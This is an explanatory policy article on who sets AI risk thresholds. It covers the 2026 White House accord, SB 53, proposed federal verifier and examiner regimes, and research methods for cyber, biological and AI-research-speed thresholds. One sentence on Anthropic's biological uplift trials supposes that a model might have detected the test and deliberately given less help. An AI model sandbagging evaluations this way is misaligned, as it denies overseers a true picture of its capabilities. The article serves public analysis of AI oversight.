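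The White House has been more open about a separate set of voluntary commitments, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which AI companies and President Trump signed on 29 September 2026. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general, as the law firm Arnold & Porter explained in November. Reuters reported on 3 December that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX (xAI's parent company) had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the month. Minimum standards for their internal controls are due by 31 January 2027.

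Internal controls are the procedures a company uses to make sure it follows its own rules. In finance, they might require a second person to approve a large payment. At an AI company, they might require a safety team to sign off on test results before a release, or forbid a product's managers from changing a test after seeing the score. An auditor could check whether the company followed these procedures, but would not necessarily judge whether the threshold was in the right place, just as a financial auditor does not usually decide whether a company should have made a risky investment.

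The accord would therefore supervise companies' own thresholds, unless the January standards go further than their name suggests. It could still fix a weakness in most company frameworks, which make no provision for internal auditors. Good controls would make it harder for a company to ignore its own limits.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic also plan a standards body. If the body agreed on a threshold for, say, help with biological weapons, its members would share that threshold and would not have to fear that the others were using a laxer one. The threshold might also gain some legal weight, because SB 53 requires developers to describe how they incorporate "industry-consensus best practices" into their frameworks. A state official could then ask a company why it had departed from the standard.

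But companies would still set the threshold, and they would share an interest in one they could all meet. The three already belong to the Frontier Model Forum, which has compared thresholds without setting a common one. The new body could replace each company's separate thresholds, but nobody representing the public would make the decision.

### Proposals for federal rules

Members of Congress and campaigners have proposed giving the U.S. federal government more of the decision. The *FRONTIER Act*, which Representative Jay Obernolte introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, would have the government license independent organisations to examine the largest developers.

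The Office of Rep. Trahan's *FRONTIER Act section by section* (2026) explains that each of these developers would have to hire a licensed verifier for ongoing assessment. The verifier would decide whether the developer's framework, governance, monitoring and safeguards achieved "acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". The bill would also require large developers to report catastrophic risks from their models, including models they use only internally, and would allow penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day.

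This would be a significant change from SB 53. Maple can comply with California's law by keeping a weak promise, but under the federal bill a verifier could conclude that the promise itself was too weak. Maple would still write its own thresholds, but it would not control the judgement of whether they were adequate. The bill's effect would depend heavily on whether different verifiers applied the same standard. Developers would hire and presumably pay the verifiers, which would give them some reason to be lenient, although the government could take away their licences.

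Americans for Responsible Innovation, a campaign group, proposes in its *Frontier AI Framework* (2026) that the US federal government set binding safety standards for each developer's framework. The government would draw on industry practice, its own technical analysis and independent experts, and its examiners would check that developers complied. Private verifiers would help only later, once there was a market for them that could resist control by the companies they examine.

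In September 2026, ARI (2026) and a coalition including Consumer Reports, Public Citizen and the Future of Life Institute made a similar demand in a letter to Senate leaders. They asked that any federal law empower "the government, not AI companies" to set mandatory standards. They also wanted mandatory independent audits, more examination of models before companies deploy them internally or externally, and freedom for states to adopt further rules.

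Under ARI's description of the standards, the government could either require every framework to include a measurable biological threshold and let the company choose the level, much as the EU code does, or set the level itself. Only the second option would replace company thresholds.

*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), an unsigned proposal from November, is more specific. It objects that companies "are deciding for themselves which models are dangerous" and how much protection is enough. Under the proposal, the standards agency NIST would work with the Department of Energy's national laboratories and with defence, intelligence and health agencies to set hazard levels for AI models and the safeguards each level requires.

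The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. The agencies would test them against real incidents and publish them within six months, with a plan for implementing them. Teams of federal examiners would work inside the companies, as bank examiners do at large American banks. They would have full access to the companies' models and facilities and would check that the safeguards matched each model's risk.

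This plan would replace company thresholds most clearly of all. A company could still set stricter limits, or limits for dangers the levels left out, such as harmful manipulation. But it could no longer decide that a model capable of helping with a biological weapon fell below the level that required strong protection. The examiners would also see evidence companies now withhold from the public, such as the material Anthropic removed from METR's report.

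The proposal's hazard levels are based on those used for nuclear facilities and biological laboratories. The Department of Energy sorts nuclear facilities largely by the amount of radioactive material they hold and how far the harm from an accident could spread. An inspector can check the amount against a published list. Nobody has a comparable way to measure how dangerous an AI model is, so the agencies would first have to choose tests and decide which results put a model in each level. They would face the same problems with vague wording and unreliable tests that companies face now, though they would also have classified information about weapons and attackers.

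Federal agencies that set the levels would also face political pressure, as the concerns PBS News reported about NIST's AI testing centre suggest. An administration might prefer lax levels if it wanted American companies to stay ahead, or strict ones if it was in a dispute with a particular company. The proposal tries to limit this pressure by confining the examiners to national security and keeping them out of business decisions and content moderation, but it has no similar protection for the people who would set the levels.

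*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* does not suggest what any of the levels should be. The agencies would have six months to work them out. That is less than the nearly nine months ministers had between Seoul and Paris, but only one government would have to agree.

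## Could common thresholds be worked out?

A government agency with six months to set common thresholds could build on existing research. Researchers have described a general method for deriving thresholds, recommended some for eight kinds of risk and, in July 2026, tried to work out common ones for three dangers that most AI companies track.

### From an acceptable risk to a test

The two-step approach of Koessler and colleagues starts with an acceptable level of risk and derives capability thresholds from it. To derive them, experts need a risk model, which is a description of how a capability could lead to harm, with an estimate of how likely each step is.

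Suppose a government decides that no AI model may add more than one in 1,000 to the yearly chance of a deadly biological attack. Suppose also that experts estimate 20 groups attempt one each year, each with a one in 100,000 chance of success without AI. The yearly risk is then about 20 in 100,000. The government's limit allows another 100 in 100,000, which makes 120 in 100,000 in total, or six in 100,000 for each group. A model would cross the capability threshold if it raised a group's chance of success above six in 100,000. The company would still need a test, such as a laboratory trial with novices, to measure how close its model was to that level.

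If 200 groups instead attempt an attack each year, the risk without AI is 200 in 100,000. The limit allows 300 in 100,000, or 1.5 in 100,000 for each group. The threshold has fallen from a sixfold increase to a 1.5-fold increase, although views on how much risk is acceptable have not changed.

Nobody knows the real number of groups, and most other inputs are just as uncertain, so Koessler and colleagues want risk estimates to inform decisions without dictating them, at least until the science improves. A government that followed the calculation mechanically might ban a fairly safe model or allow a dangerous one because the estimated number of terrorists was wrong. An estimate above the limit could oblige the company to notify its board or a regulator, or to run more tests with outsiders, rather than lead to a ban.

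Even a rough risk calculation can correct some mistakes. When Koessler and colleagues wrote, companies mostly asked whether a capability could cause a catastrophe, and paid less attention to how likely a catastrophe was. That can make a threshold too strict, since attackers may have no access to the model or society may have good defences. Measuring different dangers in a common unit, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company was much more cautious about one than another.

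### "Good, not perfect"

In February 2025, Raman and colleagues at the University of California, Berkeley, recommended setting "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety when evidence is scarce, rather than waiting for reliable estimates.

Under their threshold for weapons, a model poses an intolerable risk if it is "substantially more useful" than internet archives, scientific literature and technical manuals to someone who wants to use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. The comparison covers information, planning and support in carrying out the attack.

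They use "substantial" to mean more than detectable. They would not call it intolerable if a large trial showed beyond doubt that a model made people's answers 10% more accurate, but they would take that result as a reason to look harder for other dangerous abilities.

Testers compare the model with a base case, which in this threshold is the use of books and websites. Raman and colleagues warn against using only other AI models as the base case, because that lets risk rise gradually from one model to the next. They worry most about models with published weights, which nobody can withdraw.

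They also want a margin of safety. For a model whose weights a company plans to publish, they suggest a threshold about halfway to a human expert's ability. For some thresholds, they would ignore a model's safeguards, because users could get around virtually all safeguards at the time.

Testers can add a further safety margin when they interpret their results. Suppose the limit is a doubling of novices' success, and a trial finds that a model increases it 1.5 times, with a confidence interval from 1.1 to 2.4. The best estimate is below the limit, but the true figure could be above it. Raman and colleagues would ask for a larger trial.

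They think governments, companies, researchers, civil society and affected communities should set the thresholds together, partly because people differ in how much harm they can bear. Damage to infrastructure that a rich country could afford to repair might be catastrophic in a poor one.

If every company followed this advice, they would all use a similar base case and err in the same direction. Their thresholds could still differ, because two companies could disagree about whether a 50% improvement was "substantial". For some other dangers, the recommendations contain sample sentences that leave the numbers for others to fill in, such as a speedup of "y%" in AI development that makes a loss of control "z%" more likely.

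### A price for cyberattacks

Anterola and colleagues tried to supply some numbers. For cyberattacks, they start from the harm that one would expect in an average year:

expected harm = attempts per year × chance of success × harm per success

One method subtracts the harm expected without AI, then multiplies the remainder by a number based on how freely a company releases its model. The number is roughly 0.5 for public access with safety filters and 1 for unfiltered public access through the company's own servers. It is 2 for published weights, because users can remove the safeguards.

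For example, Anterola and colleagues assume that large companies would face 50,000 ransomware attempts a year without AI, and that half would succeed at a cost of $4 million each. The yearly harm would be $100 billion. They also assume that public access to a model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos Preview would lead to another 5,000 attempts, of which 60% would succeed. Those 3,000 additional successful attacks would cause $12 billion of extra harm.

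They repeat the calculation for ten kinds of attack, which the table combines into four groups.

| Kind of attack | Extra harm per year under public access |
|---|---|
| Phishing and simple malware | $26.40 billion |
| Business email fraud and ransomware against smaller firms | $23.25 billion |
| Ransomware and data theft against large companies | $18.00 billion |
| Advanced attacks, including on critical infrastructure | $0.25 billion |
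| Total | $67.90 billion |

To keep the extra harm below $1 billion a year, a company would have to reduce public access to about 1.5% of what it would otherwise be. This is consistent with the appendix total of $67.9 billion, since $1 billion is about 1.5% of that amount.

The arithmetic is sound, but Anterola and colleagues acknowledge that they chose most of the inputs themselves to illustrate the method. The main outside figure is an estimate that cybercrime costs the world $500 billion a year, with a 90% confidence interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. They chose the numbers for the ten kinds of attack so that the harm without AI would total $500 billion. A company could allow 7.4% of public access if the true cost is $100 billion, but only 0.74% if it is $1 trillion.

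Other assumptions could raise or lower the total. The calculation includes only new attempts. If existing ransomware attackers also used the model, and their success rate rose from 50% to 60%, they would cause another $20 billion of harm.

On the other hand, Anterola and colleagues don't subtract the harm that AI could prevent by helping defenders. If defensive AI cancelled out all the extra harm in the first two rows of the table, the total would fall to about $18 billion. The 60% success rate may also be too high, since it comes from a simulated network. When they instead multiply estimates for each stage of such an attack, they get 8.4%. That rate would reduce the $18 billion for attacks on large companies to about $2.5 billion.

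Their firmest conclusion is that public access to such a model would cause more than $1 billion of extra harm a year. But combining the stronger defences and the 8.4% success rate with the lowest estimate of world cybercrime gives only about $0.55 billion. That combination is extreme, and the conclusion may well be right, but it too depends on the inputs.

The $1 billion limit is a bigger problem. It comes from California's SB 53, which applies it to damage from a single incident. The $67.9 billion, by contrast, is an annual total, mostly from small crimes, including 1.92 million successful phishing attacks at $10,000 each. Anterola and colleagues admit the mismatch and use $1 billion only as a rough reference. As an annual limit it would be very strict, because it is 0.2% of their estimate for existing cybercrime. A government might want to be that strict, but it would have to make its own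 case for the figure.

### One complete attack

The cyber threshold that Anterola and colleagues propose doesn't depend on these dollar figures. It could hardly depend on them, because by their calculations even a model that always failed the simulated network attack would cause $49.9 billion of extra harm under public access.

A model would cross their lowest threshold by completing all 32 steps of that simulated attack. Every company would test its models in the same way, with a limit of 100 million tokens (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes). No model had completed the attack before 2026. GPT-5.5 then completed it in two of ten runs, and Mythos Preview in six. Both would have crossed this threshold in April, so Anthropic, as well as OpenAI, would have had to strengthen its safeguards.

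The limit on tokens matters because models do better when they can work for longer. In earlier tests, raising the limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved results by up to 59%, with no sign of levelling off. A company that chose its own limit could set it low enough to make a dangerous model look harmless.

To prevent a single lucky run from deciding the result, Anterola and colleagues propose that a model crosses the threshold only if the lower end of an exact confidence interval for its success rate is above zero. An exact interval accounts for the small number of runs. For two successes in ten runs, it extends from about 3% to 56%.

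This rule does not work as intended. The lower end of the 95% interval is above zero whenever a model succeeds even once, so one success is enough to meet the rule, whether in ten runs or 1,000. For one success in ten runs, the lower end is about 0.25%, because a model with that true success rate would have a 2.5% chance of at least one success, which is the usual cut-off for a 95% interval. Extra runs make the threshold easier to cross. A model that succeeds 1% of the time would have about a 10% chance of crossing it in ten runs and a 63% chance in 100.

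One remedy is to require the lower end of the interval to exceed a chosen level, such as 5%. A model would then need three successes in ten, so Mythos Preview would cross the threshold and GPT-5.5 would not. But somebody would have to defend the choice of 5%, and Anterola and colleagues hoped to avoid that argument by using zero. Another remedy is to drop the interval and accept one success as enough. This is also reasonable because a model is unlikely to complete 32 connected steps by accident, although testers should check the run for errors.

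A run of failures is also weak evidence of safety. A model that fails all ten runs could still have a true success rate as high as 31%. If a government applied the more cautious approach of Raman and colleagues and wanted the upper end of the interval below 5%, the model would have to fail 72 times in a row. A government that uses the upper end asks for proof that the model is safe, rather than waiting for proof that it is dangerous, as it would if it used the lower end.

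The most advanced models had already crossed the lowest threshold by spring 2026, so a government would also need higher ones. Anterola and colleagues suggest one for finding software vulnerabilities without human help and another for breaking into well-defended systems, but do not say what scores would meet them. They also use the same simulated attack to measure both their lowest level and complete, unaided intrusion, so the order of the levels needs more work.

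### Phishing and other common crimes

The simulated attack tests a skill that matters mainly for attacks on large companies, but most of the harm in the dollar calculation comes from phishing, fraud and other common crimes. Jackson and colleagues, another Berkeley team with several of the same members, propose a way to cover those crimes as well.

They recommend Bayesian networks, which are diagrams of linked factors with a probability for each. For phishing, the factors might include how convincing a model's messages are, how well it picks victims, how much of the work it automates and how many messages filters catch. When new evidence changes the probability of one factor, a computer updates the others.

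Suppose experts think there is a 10% chance that AI phishing has outpaced defences. A new study finds that people click on AI-written messages unusually often. The experts believe this result had an 80% chance of appearing if defences had been outpaced, and a 20% chance otherwise. Out of 100 such situations, defences would have been outpaced in ten, and the result would appear in eight of those ten and in 18 of the other 90. The new probability is therefore eight in 26, or about 31%. A government could decide beforehand that companies must add safeguards once the probability passes, say, 50%.

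There is some real evidence of this kind. Jackson and colleagues cite an experiment in which 54% of people clicked on links in messages from an automated AI system, about the same share as for messages from human experts, compared with 12% for ordinary phishing messages. They also report that recorded phishing attacks roughly quadrupled between the second quarters of 2020 and 2025, but AI may explain only part of that increase.

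Much of the rest would be guesswork. If one factor in an ordinary Bayesian network depends on five others with four possible states each, experts have to supply probabilities for 1,024 combinations. Such a network also cannot represent a loop in which attackers and defenders keep reacting to each other.

There is no agreement that this is the best method. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling*, which draws on a workshop with 22 experts, found no consensus on how to model AI risk and no record of catastrophes to check the results against. Most risk models also leave out many ways harm could happen, so their estimates may be too low. These estimates can still help a company compare safeguards, but they are weak evidence that an AI model's total risk is below a limit.

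The workshop participants favoured using several risk models with different assumptions, as weather forecasters do. If the models' estimates of the damage differ, but vetting customers prevents more of it than filtering answers in all of them, a regulator has learned something useful but still does not know whether the remaining risk is below a threshold.

### Biological weapons

Anterola and colleagues found too little evidence on biological weapons to support a number. Sophisticated biological attacks have been so rare that nobody can say how many people attempt one each year, how often they would succeed or how many people would die.

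One approach divides an attack into six stages, from planning to avoiding detection, and multiplies the chances of success at each. Models already do well on written questions about planning. On a test of practical virology knowledge, the best models score about 52%, compared with 22% for experts. The evidence is much weaker for physical stages, such as preparing and spreading the agent.

Anthropic's trials come closest to covering the whole process. Participants scored 1.82 times as high with help from Claude Opus 4 as without it, and 1.97 times as high with Opus 4.5. Both results were just below the doubling that the company had set in advance as a warning sign. Evaluators then judged Opus 4.6 slightly less helpful than Opus 4.5. The trials were small, and Anthropic published no confidence intervals, so these differences may be due to chance. A model might also have detected the test and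 given less help than it could.

Anterola and colleagues therefore only outline a threshold. Experts would estimate how much a model helps at each stage, and a computer would combine their estimates in many simulated scenarios. A model would cross the threshold if it more than doubled an attacker's chance of success in at least a tenth of the scenarios, and if the improvement came mainly from help with obtaining, preparing or spreading the agent. Nobody has published the estimates this would need, though a group led by the research organisation FAR.AI is working on the problem for the EU.

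The condition about practical stages is debatable. Anterola and colleagues argue that better planning and design would leave the overall chance of success unchanged while the practical obstacles remain, but under their own formula the chance would rise. If an attacker has a 40% chance of making a good plan and then a one in 1,000 chance of completing the rest, a model that raises the first figure to 80% doubles the overall chance from four in 10,000 to eight in 10,000, though the risk is still small. A limit on the chance of success itself would deal with this more simply than a limit on how much a model multiplies that chance.

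### The pace of AI research

Anterola and colleagues propose a threshold for automated AI research based on the speed of AI progress rather than an estimate of harm. Such research has no precedent, and its main danger is that it could make other risks grow faster than people can respond. A model would cross the threshold if it sped up AI progress to at least five times the earlier trend for at least three months.

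Anterola and colleagues chose this figure to fit the existing policies of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. OpenAI's higher threshold is a fivefold speedup that lasts several months, and Anthropic's is a twofold speedup. At five times the normal pace, a company makes 15 months of progress in three months, a gain of 12 months. At double the pace, it gains the same 12 months over a year. They therefore treat the two thresholds as equivalent.

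The two thresholds are equivalent only in that case. If AI doubled a company's normal pace of progress for five years, the company would gain five extra years of progress without crossing the fivefold threshold, but it would meet Anthropic's threshold in the first year. A minimum that every company can already accept may therefore be too weak to apply when one company's own threshold has been met.

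The measurement itself is simple. In Anthropic's combined index of benchmark scores, Opus 4.5 scored 145 and Mythos Preview, released 134 days later, scored 161, a rate of about 43.6 points a year. Two earlier Claude models, released 357 days apart, also differed by 16 points, which gives a normal rate of about 16.4. Progress had become 2.7 times faster, which was not enough for Mythos Preview to cross the threshold.

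A company could lower this result by delaying a model's release. If Anthropic had released Mythos Preview 134 days later, the same improvement would have looked only 1.3 times as fast as normal. Anterola and colleagues would rather use the date when a company finishes training a model, but companies often keep that date private, so outside auditors might have to check it. An index also can't show whether AI or extra computing power caused a speedup, but Anterola and colleagues suggest that very fast progress may call for more safeguards whatever the cause.

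### What governments could agree on now

Governments could adopt some common thresholds without solving all these problems. The table shows what seems feasible for each danger.

| Danger | Feasible now | Still missing |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattack | A standard simulated attack as the lowest threshold, with a fixed token limit and number of runs | Scores for higher thresholds, and evidence of how well restricted access works |
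| Biological weapons | A common base case, a standard trial and a wide margin of safety | Estimates of how much AI helps with the practical stages |
| Automated AI research | A common measure of progress that includes unreleased models | Agreement on what pace is too fast |

The cyber threshold is the closest to being ready. A government could require stronger safeguards after one confirmed success, and outsiders with access to the model could repeat the test. For biological weapons, a government could set a provisional limit, such as a doubling of novices' success in a standard trial, and revise it as the evidence improved. No risk model yet supports that number, so the government would be choosing it out of caution. A common limit on the probability of a catastrophe is much further off for all three dangers.

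Better data would not settle how much harm is acceptable, because governments that agree on the estimates could still set different limits. Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access with safety filters to a model like Mythos Preview would cause about $39 billion of extra cybercrime a year, while access for vetted customers only would cause about $0.3 billion. A government willing to accept $1 billion would allow only vetted customers, but one that put more value on what everyone else could do with the model might accept $50 billion and allow filtered public access.

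Researchers also disagree about whether benefits should count. Koessler and colleagues think whoever sets a limit must weigh harms against benefits and consider the cost of safeguards. Raman and colleagues would do this for risks approaching the limit, but believe no benefit can justify an intolerable risk.

The choice of unit raises a similar problem. If a government measures harm in dollars, an attack on a large American company may count for more than one that closes the only hospital in a poor district, even if the hospital's closure causes more deaths. If it counts only deaths, it leaves out most cybercrime.

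Jackson and colleagues call the definition of intolerable risk "a societal, not statistical, challenge". They add that even if most people oppose a risk, public opinion may take a long time to change safety standards.
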